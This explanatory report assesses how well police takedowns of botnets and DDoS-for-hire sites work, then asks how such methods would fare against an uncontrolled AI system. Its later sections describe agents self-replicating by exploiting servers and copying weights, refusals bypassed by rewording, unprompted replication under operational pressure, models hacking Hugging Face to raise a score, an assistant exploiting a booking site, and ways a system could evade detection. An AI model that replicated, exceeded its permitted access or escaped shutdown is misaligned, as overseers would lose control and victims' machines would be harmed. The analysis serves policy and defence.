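Researchers often find that criminal activity falls for a few weeks after a takedown and then recovers. In the best-measured case, online attacks fell by 20 to 40% after police seized dozens of websites that sold them, but recovered within about six weeks. Another round of seizures nearly five months later had no clear effect.

The results for botnets vary more, partly because researchers measure different things. A takedown can permanently cut an operator off from a botnet while the computers stay infected for years, and the operator may commit the same crimes by other means.

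### Why seizure totals are a poor guide

Police announce how many servers and domain names they seize, but these totals don't show whether crime fell. Domain counts are especially misleading because criminals buy domain names in bulk. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) examined 1.52 million malicious domains that first appeared on the scanning service VirusTotal between January and May 2026. On one day in February, criminals registered 2,168 of them through a single registrar, roughly as many as police took over in the first wave of Operation Endgame.

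Some domains also do far more harm than others. Half of the domains that criminals had created received fewer than 500 lookups in the researchers' records, while the busiest received more than 2.1 billion. Police could therefore seize thousands of domains with few lookups without protecting many people.

Counting infected computers is more informative but less reliable. Van Eeten, Lone and colleagues (2016) point out in *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* that there is no authoritative worldwide count. A sinkhole identifies infected computers accurately, but only those in one botnet. A spam trap, which collects junk email and records where it came from, covers many botnets but also picks up computers that aren't infected. The sinkholes for the Conficker worm logged 223 million different IP addresses in 2009, although only several million computers were active in the botnet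 at any one time.

The hardest part of measuring a takedown's effect is working out what would have happened without it. Police choose their targets, so the botnets they leave alone aren't a fair comparison. They also choose the date, and a gang may have been about to change its methods anyway.

### How many domain names did takedowns miss?

In *Beheading Hydras* (2013), Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues checked how completely three of Microsoft's court-ordered takedowns had removed the domain names the botnets relied on. They used records from a large North American internet provider to find other names that had recently pointed to the same IP addresses as the targeted names. They then picked out the names that known malware had contacted and those that an automated system rated as suspicious.

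The ratio for each group of names is its median number of daily lookups divided by the median for the names Microsoft had targeted. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the takedown missed names that computers were still using. For names that known malware had contacted, the ratio was 0.9 in the 2011 case against the Kelihos botnet and 1.0 in a 2012 case against a Zeus botnet. Microsoft had apparently dealt with most of the known names in both cases.

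In a third case, against the Nitol botnet in 2012, the ratio was 13.8. Microsoft took control of the domain 3322.org and redirected the subdomains it considered malicious, but much of the malware's traffic went to other names. The malicious subdomains that Microsoft missed got a more professional name service than before.

Finding a botnet's domain names wasn't always enough for a successful takedown. The Kelihos malware could fall back on a peer-to-peer network, and new versions appeared soon after the takedown. Microsoft's operation against Zeus seems to have taken traffic away from another organization's sinkhole because nobody coordinated the two.

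The ratios for suspicious names were higher, at 5.7 for Kelihos, 3.9 for Zeus and 19.0 for Nitol, but they are less reliable because unrelated websites can share an IP address and an automated rating doesn't prove that a name belongs to a particular botnet. When Nadji and colleagues repeated the Zeus calculation with a different set of lookup records, the ratio for suspicious names was only 1.0.

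The researchers also ran malware from 45 active botnets in a laboratory and made its domain lookups fail. Three botnets switched to a domain generation algorithm or a peer-to-peer network. The researchers concluded that domain seizures alone could probably disable the other 42, although defenders would also have to seize spare domain names for 17 of them. The experiment tested how vulnerable botnets were in 2013 and did not measure how much crime a takedown would prevent.

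### Did malware gangs slow down?

*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) examines what malware gangs did after police acted against them. The study used download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security software, covering one day a week for a year from October 2015. Authorities targeted three malware operations during that year, and each responded differently.

The Dridex gang became more active. Authorities redirected its traffic to sinkholes from October 9 to December 8, 2015, but the number of servers delivering Dridex kept growing until late February 2016. More of these servers were in the United States, which was leading the takedown. The malware also began installing other criminals' programs, including rival banking malware. The researchers suggest that this may have been "defiance", a criminology term for responding to a penalty by offending more.

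The evidence for defiance is weak. The records begin on October 1, so they cover only two days before the operation, and Dridex may already have been growing. Authorities may also have redirected the servers that controlled infected computers but not those that delivered the malware.

Dorkbot, a worm that spread through channels such as USB drives and instant messages, lost many of its delivery servers after a seizure in December 2015. The loss was brief, and downloads of the malware hardly changed. Its operators had already been rotating between servers in different countries before police acted, so losing some servers may not have mattered much.

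The third case was Upatre, a loader that delivered the banking malware Dyre. Downloads of Upatre fell sharply in the weeks after Russian police arrested Dyre's operators in Moscow in November 2015. In April 2016, Upatre's operators switched from spreading it mostly through email services to using domain names that apparently came from a domain generation algorithm. The researchers found 139 such names on one day. They call the switch displacement, meaning that offenders respond to police by changing their methods, targets or location. But the switch came five months after the arrests, so the gang may have had another reason for it.

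Ife and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't establish causes. They knew little about what police had done in each operation, and botnets targeted for takedowns may be unusual. They also summarize earlier work by Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, who modeled how much spam came from different internet providers and found that most takedowns had little effect on spam after six weeks. Takedowns that included seizures seemed to work best in the long run.

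### Two rounds of seizures against DDoS-for-hire websites

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) uses much better data because several of the researchers worked with the police. They helped rank the targets beforehand and hosted the notice that visitors to seized websites saw.

The targets were DDoS-for-hire services, also called booters. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Booter subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and customers include teenagers trying to disrupt an online exam and gamers trying to knock an opponent offline. A booter can attack without a botnet by sending small requests with a false return address to badly configured servers, which then send much larger replies to the victim.

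On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized the domain names of 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. Authorities also charged or arrested seven people in the United States and Britain. On May 5, 2023, they seized the domain names of 11 booters, nine of which had come back after the December seizures.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Domain names seized | 49 | 13 |
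| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new name to reopening | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Share of seized names registered in the United States | 88% | 69% |
| Effect on attacks | Down 20–40% for at most six weeks | No clear effect |

The booters reopened more easily than they regained their customers. After the December takedown, the new websites attracted 80 to 90% fewer visits than the old ones, even though most had nearly the same name. After the May takedown, visits to the reopened sites fell by another 70% but recovered within two weeks, probably because the remaining customers were more committed.

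The researchers looked for a fall in attacks in data from two networks of honeypots, from the DDoS protection company NETSCOUT, and from the booters' own published totals. Honeypots are decoy servers that look badly configured and record attempts to misuse them. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how far attacks had fallen below the level expected from the trend and the time of year. The percentages in the table are converted from the model's published coefficients.

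| Source | Weekly attacks before and after December 14, 2022 | Fall in the model | Change in the model at Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% | Down 37% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% | Not significant |
| NETSCOUT, attacks using the UDP protocol | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% | Down 18% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 13% | Not significant |

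The last column gives reason for caution, because two of the four sources show a fall about as large in December 2021, when police had seized no booters, as in December 2022. Vu and colleagues think the takedown probably did matter, because 2022 was the only year when all four sources showed a significant fall. But they treat their estimate as an upper limit that may include a Christmas lull. The 2022 fall was clear only for attacks using UDP, an internet protocol that booters commonly exploit. NETSCOUT recorded fewer attacks using another protocol, TCP, but that change wasn't statistically significant.

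The number of attacks recovered, although many of the seized booters never came back. The two largest booters accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters claimed, and both survived the two rounds of seizures. New, smaller services replaced much of the rest. Customers could also find alternatives fairly easily, since about a quarter of the IP addresses that visited one seized site also visited another. When police seized 15 domain names in 2018, the number of attacks also took about six weeks to recover. Seizing more than three times as many names in 2022 therefore doesn't seem to have delayed the recovery any longer.

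### Can police put customers off?

Police also tried to reduce demand. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) set up fake booters, which warned people who registered that DDoS attacks are illegal. The sites received about 7,000 visits in the two months around the December seizures but were mostly inactive after about a week.

An earlier NCA campaign had a more convincing result, partly because other countries served as a comparison group. From December 2017 to June 2018, the agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google ads that warned people in Britain who searched for DDoS services. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on other countries kept rising, according to earlier research that Vu and colleagues summarize. The effect disappeared soon after the ads ended, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

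Fear of arrest may have lasted longer. On Hack Forums, a popular website for amateur hackers, people once said British police lacked the skill to catch them. After the seizures, users were more likely to talk about the risk of arrest and rarely described booters as legal. This evidence covers only what people wrote on one forum, which may no longer attract many booter customers.

### Infections that outlast the takedown

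Conficker's operators gave up but its infections remained, which is almost the opposite of what happened with the booters. Asghari and colleagues studied sinkhole records for 62 countries through September 2014. Because the operators were gone, changes in the number of infections mostly reflected cleanup.

In the median country, infections fell by about 37% a year, so half of the infected computers would still carry the worm after a year and a half. Cleanup seemed even slower than the replacement of Windows XP computers, so many infections may have ended only when the owner bought a new machine.

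Germany, Australia, Ireland and several other countries had national centers that helped internet providers warn infected customers. The researchers found no visible effect of these centers on cleanup. That doesn't prove warnings are useless. Some internet providers may have ignored Conficker because it was no longer doing much harm, and staff at the German center said that most of the country's response came before the center opened.

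About 284,000 of the machines with Conficker also had Gameover Zeus, according to The Register (2015). Conficker did not necessarily cause the Gameover Zeus infections, because a badly maintained computer is likely to be infected with both.

Malware that spreads by itself can replace the infections it loses. Mozi is a peer-to-peer botnet of routers, video recorders and other household devices. In late 2023, somebody used the botnet's own network to send out a program that removed the malware. Nobody has established who did it, but suspects include Mozi's authors and the Chinese authorities.

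*MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025. Earlier studies counted 10,000 to 20,000 a day in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022. Infected devices still scan for others with old security flaws and infect them. Although the totals are similar, infections could have dropped sharply after the removal program went out and then recovered. Either way, removing the malware once wasn't enough while the devices remained vulnerable.

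### Why the results differ

A booter needs a website, a way to send traffic and a way to reach its customers. When police seize its domain name, the operator can buy another and announce it on the messaging service Telegram. Emotet's operators had also lost their infected computers, which is probably one reason they stayed away for almost ten months while booters returned much faster.

Conficker and Mozi don't need an operator to keep a computer infected, so police can succeed against the people who run such a botnet without reducing infections much. A takedown may still prevent a great deal of harm. A computer whose malware can reach only a sinkhole is much less dangerous than one that can receive new ransomware, though each counts as one infection.

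Researchers' conclusions can also depend on whether they study one criminal product or the whole market. After the 2014 operation against the Gameover Zeus botnet, the CryptoLocker ransomware that the botnet had helped spread practically disappeared. But new kinds of ransomware soon replaced it, according to *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017). A researcher who counted only CryptoLocker infections would see a complete success, even though the total number of ransomware attacks might have barely changed.

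Operation Endgame's published totals don't show how many ransomware attacks it prevented. The six-week figure for booters is no substitute, because a ransomware group that loses a loader has to find another way into companies' networks. That may take much longer than opening an account with another booter, or almost no time if the group already has another supplier.

### Are the benefits worth the cost?

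The best argument for takedowns is that even a temporary drop in crime spares victims. If the Hopscotch honeypots recorded 20,000 fewer attacks a week for six weeks, that is 120,000 fewer on one measurement network. The drop also came over Christmas, when many people play online games. Nearly half of the booters seized in December never returned, and those that did lost most of their visitors.

Takedowns can also help victims in ways that attack counts don't measure. During the Gameover Zeus operation, investigators found a database of about 500,000 CryptoLocker victims, which helped them set up a website where victims could recover their files. Police may also do some good without closing a criminal market. *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026), a work of economic theory, finds that interrupting only some deliveries makes such a market less efficient and reduces sellers' earnings. Vu and colleagues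 note that governments spend tens of billions of dollars a year to disrupt the drug trade, whereas operations against online markets are small.

Critics can reply that police removed the weakest sellers and left the more determined ones in business. The total number of attacks recovered, and every booter that police seized in a second round in May came back. After registering a new domain name, these operators also reopened faster than after the first round. Fewer of the domain names seized in May were registered in the United States, and if that continues, American courts will lose some of their power over such sites.

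Ricaldi, Kyurkchiev and Pekaric (2026), in *A Bulletproof Business?*, used software to classify 1.1 million Telegram messages from criminal communities. In about 38% of the messages advertising hosting and similar services, sellers claimed the service could withstand complaints, police action or takedowns. Five of the ten busiest advertisers sold in more than one community, so closing one community wouldn't fully stop them.

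The evidence that takedowns displace crime is stronger than the evidence that criminals learn from them how to resist. Attack volumes recovered while the seized booters remained much less popular. Part of the evidence for learning comes from 11 booters, but these took longer to return in May than in December. Sellers who advertise protection from police may not be able to provide it. And in 2013, years after the Conficker takedown, 25 of the 45 botnets that Nadji and colleagues tested had no backup plan.

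On these results, the December seizures are easier to justify than those in May. They removed 23 services and probably reduced attacks for several weeks, while the May seizures produced little measurable benefit. Police might achieve more by limiting a second round to the largest surviving services, or by acting just before attacks usually increase. Vu and colleagues don't estimate what either round cost, so their figures don't show whether a few weeks with fewer attacks were worth the investigators' time.

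## Which of these methods would work against an uncontrolled AI system?

Police disabled Avalanche, Emotet and Qakbot by interrupting communication between the infected computers and the people who controlled them. The malware often stayed in place, but most infected computers do little harm until somebody sends them an instruction or a new program. Anyone with suitable hardware and a copy of an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it. An AI system that has its own weights can therefore keep choosing its next step on the machine where it runs, without new instructions or programs, even if police cut off its operator.

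An uncontrolled AI system is one that keeps running or acting even though the people responsible for it cannot direct or stop it. How police could act against such a system depends mainly on where the model runs. It may run at a company that sells access to it, on rented servers that hold a copy of the weights, or on hijacked machines, using weights that anyone can download.

No police force seems to have taken down an uncontrolled AI system yet, so most of the results in the table are inferences from how these systems work.

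| Method | Model hosted by a company | Copied weights on rented servers | Open weights on hijacked machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking the account or key | Stops the agent until it gets another key | There is no key to revoke | There is no key to revoke |
| Cutting off command servers | Works, because the company's own servers play this part | Stops outside orders, but the model keeps running | Stops outside orders, but the model keeps running |
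| Seizing domains | Works against websites and relays that sell access | Can interrupt the system's income or messages | Can interrupt messages between copies |
| Sinkholing | Can identify the users of a relay | Finds copies only if they contact a shared address | Finds copies only if they contact a shared address |
| Delivering a file through the system's own channel | Possible in principle, but revoking the key is simpler | Works only if the copies accept outside updates | Works only if the copies accept outside updates |
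| Seizing or switching off hardware | Rarely necessary | The best option, if police find every copy and the hosts cooperate | Works one machine at a time, and each belongs to a victim |

### An agent that depends on a company's model

An AI agent has two parts, a model and a smaller program that connects the model to other software. The program sends the model a description of a task. The model replies with the next step, such as a command to run, and the program carries it out and reports the result. The program can run on any laptop, but if the model belongs to a company such as OpenAI or Google, every step depends on an answer from the company's servers.

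Each request carries an API key, a string of characters that identifies the customer's account. Once the company revokes the key or closes the account, its servers reject the next request and the agent stops partway through its task. The company can do this without a foreign government's help or access to anyone's computer. Ordinary programs that the agent has already started can keep running, though, so somebody may still have to shut them down.

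Companies have already dealt with some malware that uses their models. In November 2025 Google described PROMPTFLUX, which periodically queried Google's Gemini model for new code to help it evade antivirus programs. The developer had written an API key into the malware, and Google disabled the assets behind it. This was an easy case because PROMPTFLUX couldn't yet break into a network. In February 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* reported that Google had seen several malware families calling Gemini while they ran.

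Defenders can also search for keys inside programs. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes a search of a year's worth of files on VirusTotal that found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless programs whose developers had leaked a key by accident, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. But the researchers also searched for built-in prompts, the instructions that a program sends to a model, and found MalTerminal, possibly the earliest malware to rely on a language model.

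In principle, a company could counter such malware through the code it sends back. PROMPTFLUX asked Gemini for code, so Google could have returned code that did nothing or code that removed the malware. That would raise the same questions about consent as the Emotet and Qakbot files, and a company has little reason to take that risk when it can easily revoke the key.

Criminals can also use an AI company's servers without using its models. A program called SesameOp fetched its operators' commands from an OpenAI service, much as Glassworm did from Google Calendar. Decipher's *Google* (2025) reports that Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the activity and disabled the key SesameOp used. The service was acting as an ordinary command channel, which OpenAI could close because it ran the service.

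Revocation works less well when the agent is an innocent person's assistant. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* describes an experiment in which a malicious email got an AI email assistant to copy the email's hidden instructions into new messages, which then infected other people's assistants. Closing those accounts would punish the victims. Filtering out the message would be better, but language models have no firm boundary between instructions and the text they process, so the provider can't be sure of catching every version.

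### Microsoft's case against sellers of stolen access

The closest thing to a takedown of an AI service began in late July 2024, when Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make images its rules prohibit. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a group had stolen keys from several customers and distributed a program in which users typed a description of the picture they wanted. A relay server passed the request, with a stolen key, to Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's image model. Users made thousands of harmful images this way, including sexual images of celebrities.

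Microsoft revoked the group's access, according to teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform*. But the sellers could still look for more keys, and some had versions of the relay that worked with other companies' models. In December 2024 Microsoft therefore sued ten unidentified people in the Eastern District of Virginia, the court where it had brought its first botnet case in 2010. It argued that it could sue there partly because the group used .org and .net addresses, whose registries are both in Reston, Virginia.

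The court issued a restraining order, and Microsoft seized a website the group depended on. ChannelE2E's *Microsoft Sues Hackers Over Alleged Use Of Breached Azure OpenAI Services* reports that Microsoft redirected the site's traffic to a sinkhole. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that after the seizure, some members of the group published personal details about Microsoft's lawyers, while others emailed the lawyers to blame one another. One sender described a relay with more than 3,500 users. Microsoft took the reaction as proof that its action had worked. The quarrels suggest that members had stopped trusting one another, but Microsoft gave no figures for how much stolen access was on sale before and after the seizure.

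The case shows that the old combination of a civil suit, a seized domain and a sinkhole works against people who resell access to AI. It is weaker evidence for using these methods against an AI system acting by itself, because the model stayed on Microsoft's servers and acted only on human requests.

### What if the agent gets another key?

An agent that can steal a password can probably steal an API key. According to Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, criminals whose accounts are closed by AI companies look for leaked keys, use free services that require no key, or find servers where somebody has left a model open to the internet.

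Revocation may achieve little against a persistent group, as a recent case involving another kind of credential shows. Fox Tempest sold criminals a way to disguise malware as legitimate software, using digital certificates it had obtained by fraud. Microsoft revoked more than 200 of them in October 2025, but the group carried on. In May 2026 a federal court in New York approved the seizure of its domain, partly because revocation had failed, according to Internet Cases, a legal website.

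The company must also notice the agent. According to Microsoft's complaint, automated filters look for harmful requests and suspicious patterns, which an employee may then review. Unless the abuse is severe or repeated, Microsoft then emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access. This is fair to a careless business, but an agent could use the warning to find another supplier. If the agent is using a stolen key, the email goes to the customer it was stolen from, who may not know what it is about.

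AI companies also run agents on their own machines. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined whether such agents could start "rogue deployments" inside the companies. It expected these deployments to become substantially more robust within months, as quoted by Vermes in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*. Revoking a customer's key would not stop such a deployment. The company would have to find the unauthorized processes on its own computers, though it could switch those computers off.

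### Copied weights on rented servers

A hacker or employee could steal the weights of a company's model, or the model could copy itself elsewhere. Copying itself is hard for a model that customers reach over the internet. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* notes that Claude and GPT models can't access their own weights in ordinary use. But once a copy is running elsewhere, the company that trained the model has no more control over it than anyone else.

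Running a copy of a large AI model requires a lot of hardware. A model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up 400 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. The processors that run large models often have 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill five of them. The system needs more memory for the text it is working on. By contrast, Qakbot could run on almost any Windows home computer.

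This would help the police, since few people own such machines and the companies that rent them out usually know who is paying. But it would help less with smaller models. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 122 billion parameters on two 80-gigabyte processors, at a rental price of $5 to $8 an hour. A model with 27 billion parameters needed only one processor, at $1 to $2 an hour, and did better in their test. At one byte per parameter, its weights would take up 27 gigabytes, which would fit on the best graphics cards for home computers. Developers can also store each parameter in half a byte, usually with some loss of quality, and the 400-billion-parameter model would then fit on three processors instead of five.

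Police would have their best chance of stopping an uncontrolled AI system through the company hosting it, which can suspend a server, and usually copy its disk first, without the software's cooperation. This has been done on a large scale. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes how the company worked with police in several countries in January 2026 against RedVDS, which rented cheap virtual Windows computers to fraudsters. Piracy Monitor's *Fox Tempest malware-signing service taken down by Microsoft* reports that the Fox Tempest operation took hundreds of virtual machines offline. The software on the machines did not try to move elsewhere in either case.

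An AI system could make itself harder to find by renting from many hosts under false names. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists tests of the skills this would take, such as opening an Amazon cloud account and passing a simple identity check with a fake photograph and ID. The system would also need money, which Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, suggests an agent could earn from freelance work, rewards for reporting security flaws, or crime.

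Freezing the system's accounts is worth trying, because a host will eventually suspend a server whose bill goes unpaid. That limit never applied to botnets on stolen computers. But police would have to find nearly all of the accounts. At $1 to $2 an hour, one small copy costs roughly $700 to $1,500 a month, so a single large reward could pay for it for a year or more.

### Can AI systems copy themselves?

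In November 2024 METR published an analysis of what it called rogue replication. According to Air and colleagues, the analysis treated AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. The threat was mostly a forecast at the time. A month earlier, Rohlf had judged such replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, because no existing model could find and exploit security flaws well enough.

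That reason no longer holds. In 2025 researchers reported that a model with 32 billion parameters had copied itself in 70% of attempts, though they had given it access to the target computer. In the UK institute's tests of replication skills, the success rate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but the institute tested the skills separately, in simplified environments.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published a test of the whole process. They gave an agent one prompt and the name of a server running a web application with a single planted flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, steal a login, copy the model weights and the connecting program to the server, and start a copy that answered requests. An open Qwen model with 122 billion parameters succeeded in 9 of 47 attempts (19%), and a newer one with 27 billion parameters succeeded in 16 of 48 (33%).

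These figures exclude attempts that the model refused. The larger Qwen model refused 77 of 124 times, but rewording the request could often get around this. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81%, compared with 6% for a version released nine months earlier. Claude can't access its own weights, so it was copying Qwen's. Its result therefore shows that it has the necessary skills, but doesn't show that it could escape from Anthropic's servers.

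The researchers also started the 27-billion-parameter model on a machine in Canada and left it alone. It broke into a server in the United States, from there into one in Finland, and then into one in India, exploiting a different flaw each time. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment.

A system that can replicate won't necessarily try to. The agents in this test were following instructions, and the UK institute has reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. However, in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave agents ordinary work on a realistic cluster of servers, such as keeping a service running. Over half of the models tried to replicate when under operational pressure.

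*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies it considered point in opposite directions. But the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about the models in the Palisade test, and stronger ones have come out since.

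### Copies on hijacked machines

Once a copy has the weights and the connecting program, it needs no outside server. Air and colleagues conclude that such a population of agents would have "no single off switch". In some runs the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, instead of copying them from the previous machine. Removing the model from that website might slow such a system, but it wouldn't affect existing copies, each of which can pass on the weights.

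Sinkholes would help only if the copies contacted a shared address, for example to divide up work or fetch new instructions. If they communicated directly with one another, defenders might be able to mislead them with false peers, as they have done with peer-to-peer botnets. But a copy that lost contact with the others would still have its weights and task.

Sending out an uninstaller would be harder than it was with Qakbot, when the FBI knew what it would find on the infected computers. In the Palisade tests, the agents put files in different folders and wrote different startup scripts for each copy. A police program could look for the model itself, but many companies run the same models legitimately, and deleting one of theirs would be a serious mistake. Police would also need a way into each machine, since the copies had no shared update function like Emotet's.

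Rohlf suggests that developers could build a weakness into their models, so that other computers could identify a model or limit its abilities by sending it certain text. This would be the nearest equivalent to a law-enforcement file. He acknowledges that criminals could probably remove the weakness or use models that never had it. Defenders could also try sending hidden instructions, as criminals do to AI assistants, since a system has to read outside text to do most kinds of work. They couldn't be sure that every copy would follow them, and a message posted publicly might also stop legitimate agents.

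The remaining method is to switch the machines off. Owners of infected home computers ignored Conficker for years, but a company has a strong reason to act when somebody else's work is taking up its expensive processors. Police could give the company the address of the affected server, and its staff could disconnect the server and fix the flaw before reconnecting it. If they only restarted the server, the copy of the AI system on it might start again, or another copy might break in.

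### Could authorities find and stop the copies?

One reason for optimism is that these systems are visible. Copying the 122-billion-parameter model requires moving about 119 gigabytes between machines, after which the processors run hard and a new model server appears. Scanning for more victims also creates unusual traffic. Air and colleagues expect the main obstacle to spreading to be finding machines that are both vulnerable and powerful enough, because only a small share of servers on the internet have suitable processors.

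Their test was also much easier than a real attack. The target had one simple flaw, no firewall or intrusion detection, and a login stored where the agent could find it. A security expert quoted by Futurism pointed out that the researchers had planted the flaws, and said he knew of no one who had done this with a locally run model outside a laboratory.

Rohlf compares replicating AI with the internet worms of the 2000s, some of which reached a double-digit percentage of all connected machines within hours. Worms became less common partly because software companies fixed flaws faster and defenders learned to detect and sinkhole them. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do.

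The comparison with worms has limits. A worm typically depended on one or two flaws, so a single update could stop much of its spread, whereas the agent in the Palisade test found a different way into each server. Sinkholing also does less against a program that doesn't need to contact a command server.

The main reasons for pessimism are that an AI system could spread before anyone detected it and that its activity could look normal. In the Palisade tests each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. Even if searching for victims slowed each copy to one replication a day, a single copy would become 1,024 after ten days, provided there were enough vulnerable machines. The agents also moved their files in several ways, and large transfers and busy processors are normal at companies that work with AI.

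On this evidence, authorities could probably contain a system that needs several large processors, provided hosting companies were looking for it. The pessimists have the better argument about small models, because if one that fits on a home graphics card becomes good at breaking into well-defended computers, police will lose most of the advantage that scarce hardware now gives them. Removing some copies would still reduce the harm, but a few that remained could start the spread again.

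Experts who spoke to Live Science worried less about AI escaping human control than about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks. In that case there would be a person to arrest, and an arrest is often the most lasting part of a takedown. But in the Palisade experiment, each copy passed the original prompt to the next. If a criminal gave agents a similar prompt, the copies could keep breaking into computers after the arrest.

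## Would the legal powers and the pace be enough in an AI emergency?

American police could probably get a warrant to remove an AI system from computers it had broken into. That kind of warrant would not cover a system running on rented servers or in its developer's own data center. Speed is a bigger problem than the law. The FBI began uninstalling Qakbot four days after a judge signed the warrant, but agents had been gathering evidence for at least fifteen months by then.

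### Where the remote-access warrant fits

A remote-access warrant lets one judge authorize searches in many districts. It has three tests: the crime under investigation must qualify, the computers must have been damaged without authorization, and they must be in five or more districts.

If an AI system were running on forty hijacked company servers across the United States, the damage test should be easy to meet. In the Emotet case, the U.S. Department of Justice needed only one sentence to argue that the malware had impaired the data and programs on infected computers. An AI system that breaks into a server, installs a model and takes over the processors has done at least as much. The FBI used public registration records and estimated locations for IP addresses to place Emotet victims in eight districts. Three hijacked servers in three districts would not qualify, but agents could then go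 to three judges.

It would be harder to tell the judge which computers to search than it was with Emotet. Only infected computers could communicate successfully with the Emotet servers that police had entered, so any computer that did was almost certainly infected. A copy of an AI system that contacts no other computer leaves no such evidence. The Emotet warrant listed encryption keys and servers. A warrant for an AI system would have to list the model weights and the program that connects them to other software, while excluding any copy of the same model that the server's owner uses legitimately.

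A rented server doesn't meet the damage test, because the host agreed to let the customer run software there and running a model doesn't impair the machine. Prosecutors could argue that the customer gave a false name or paid with stolen money, but defrauding the host doesn't damage its computer. Police can instead use an ordinary warrant or ask the host to suspend the customer. Another part of Rule 41 allows remote searches of computers whose location has been concealed by technical means, such as relays.

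In the developer's own data center, the damage test usually fails again, because the company owns the computers and installed the model itself. The computers may also be in fewer than five districts. These limits hardly matter if the company wants to stop the system, since its staff can switch it off, but the company might deny that anything is wrong. A search warrant lets police take evidence but doesn't order a business to stop running its model. The injunctions that prosecutors obtained against Coreflood and Dridex require fraud or illegal interception. None of the orders used against botnets plainly fits a lawful company whose model is out of control.

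### A crime without a criminal

The remaining test is whether police are investigating a particular kind of computer crime. The usual charge requires that a person knowingly sent a program or command, intending to cause damage.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the website for sharing AI models, without being told to. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with some safeguards turned off. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that the models were trying to get a high score and apparently inferred that Hugging Face had the answers. An AI agent can also hack a system without being told to while running an ordinary errand. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* describes an Australian whose AI assistant exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system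 to get him into a busy class.

The legal news site Above the Law argues that OpenAI's models intentionally tried to get into Hugging Face's systems, which is all the American statute requires. But prosecutors can't charge a model, so they would have to attribute its intent to OpenAI, which didn't share it.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, suggest using a related offense that covers reckless damage. A company that turns off a capable model's safeguards while leaving it a link to the outside world might be reckless. That is plausible, but the offense still requires intentional access to the computer, even if the damage is only reckless. The precedents they cite also involve deliberate acts. An appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, who deliberately released a self-copying program that then spread through university and military networks without further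 direction. Another court let a case proceed against Porsche over the unintended effects of a remote software update that the company had meant to send. No court has yet decided how to assess intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

British law has a similar problem. Its basic hacking offense requires a person to intend unauthorized access, so Mishcon de Reya thinks the law may not cover people who recklessly or negligently release a dangerous system.

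The gap matters less for a warrant than for a conviction, because a warrant requires only probable cause. In the first few days, a break-in by an AI system may look like the work of a human hacker. But the legal basis for a warrant weakens as evidence grows that nobody directed the system. The Emotet warrant covered information "used by the administrators" of the botnet, and an uncontrolled AI system may have no administrators.

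Powers to avert danger don't have this problem because they don't depend on anyone's guilt. Firefighters can break down a door without first establishing arson. Under the law that Germany passed in November 2026, the federal police agency BKA can ban the operation of a computer system that is a source of danger, whether or not there is a suspect. That could apply to a rented server or a developer's data center as well as a hijacked machine, but only on German territory.

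The drawback is that an operation to avert danger may end without any hearing, while a criminal investigation may lead to a trial where a defendant can challenge what police did. A narrower American solution would keep the judge and the other tests for a remote-access warrant, but drop the requirement of a human crime in cases where an AI system has damaged the computers.

### Years of preparation, days of action

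| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| German investigation before the Avalanche takedown | More than four years |
| Dutch investigation before the Emotet takedown | About a year and a half |
| FBI evidence-gathering before the Qakbot warrant | At least 15 months |
| Qakbot warrant to the first uninstaller | Four days |
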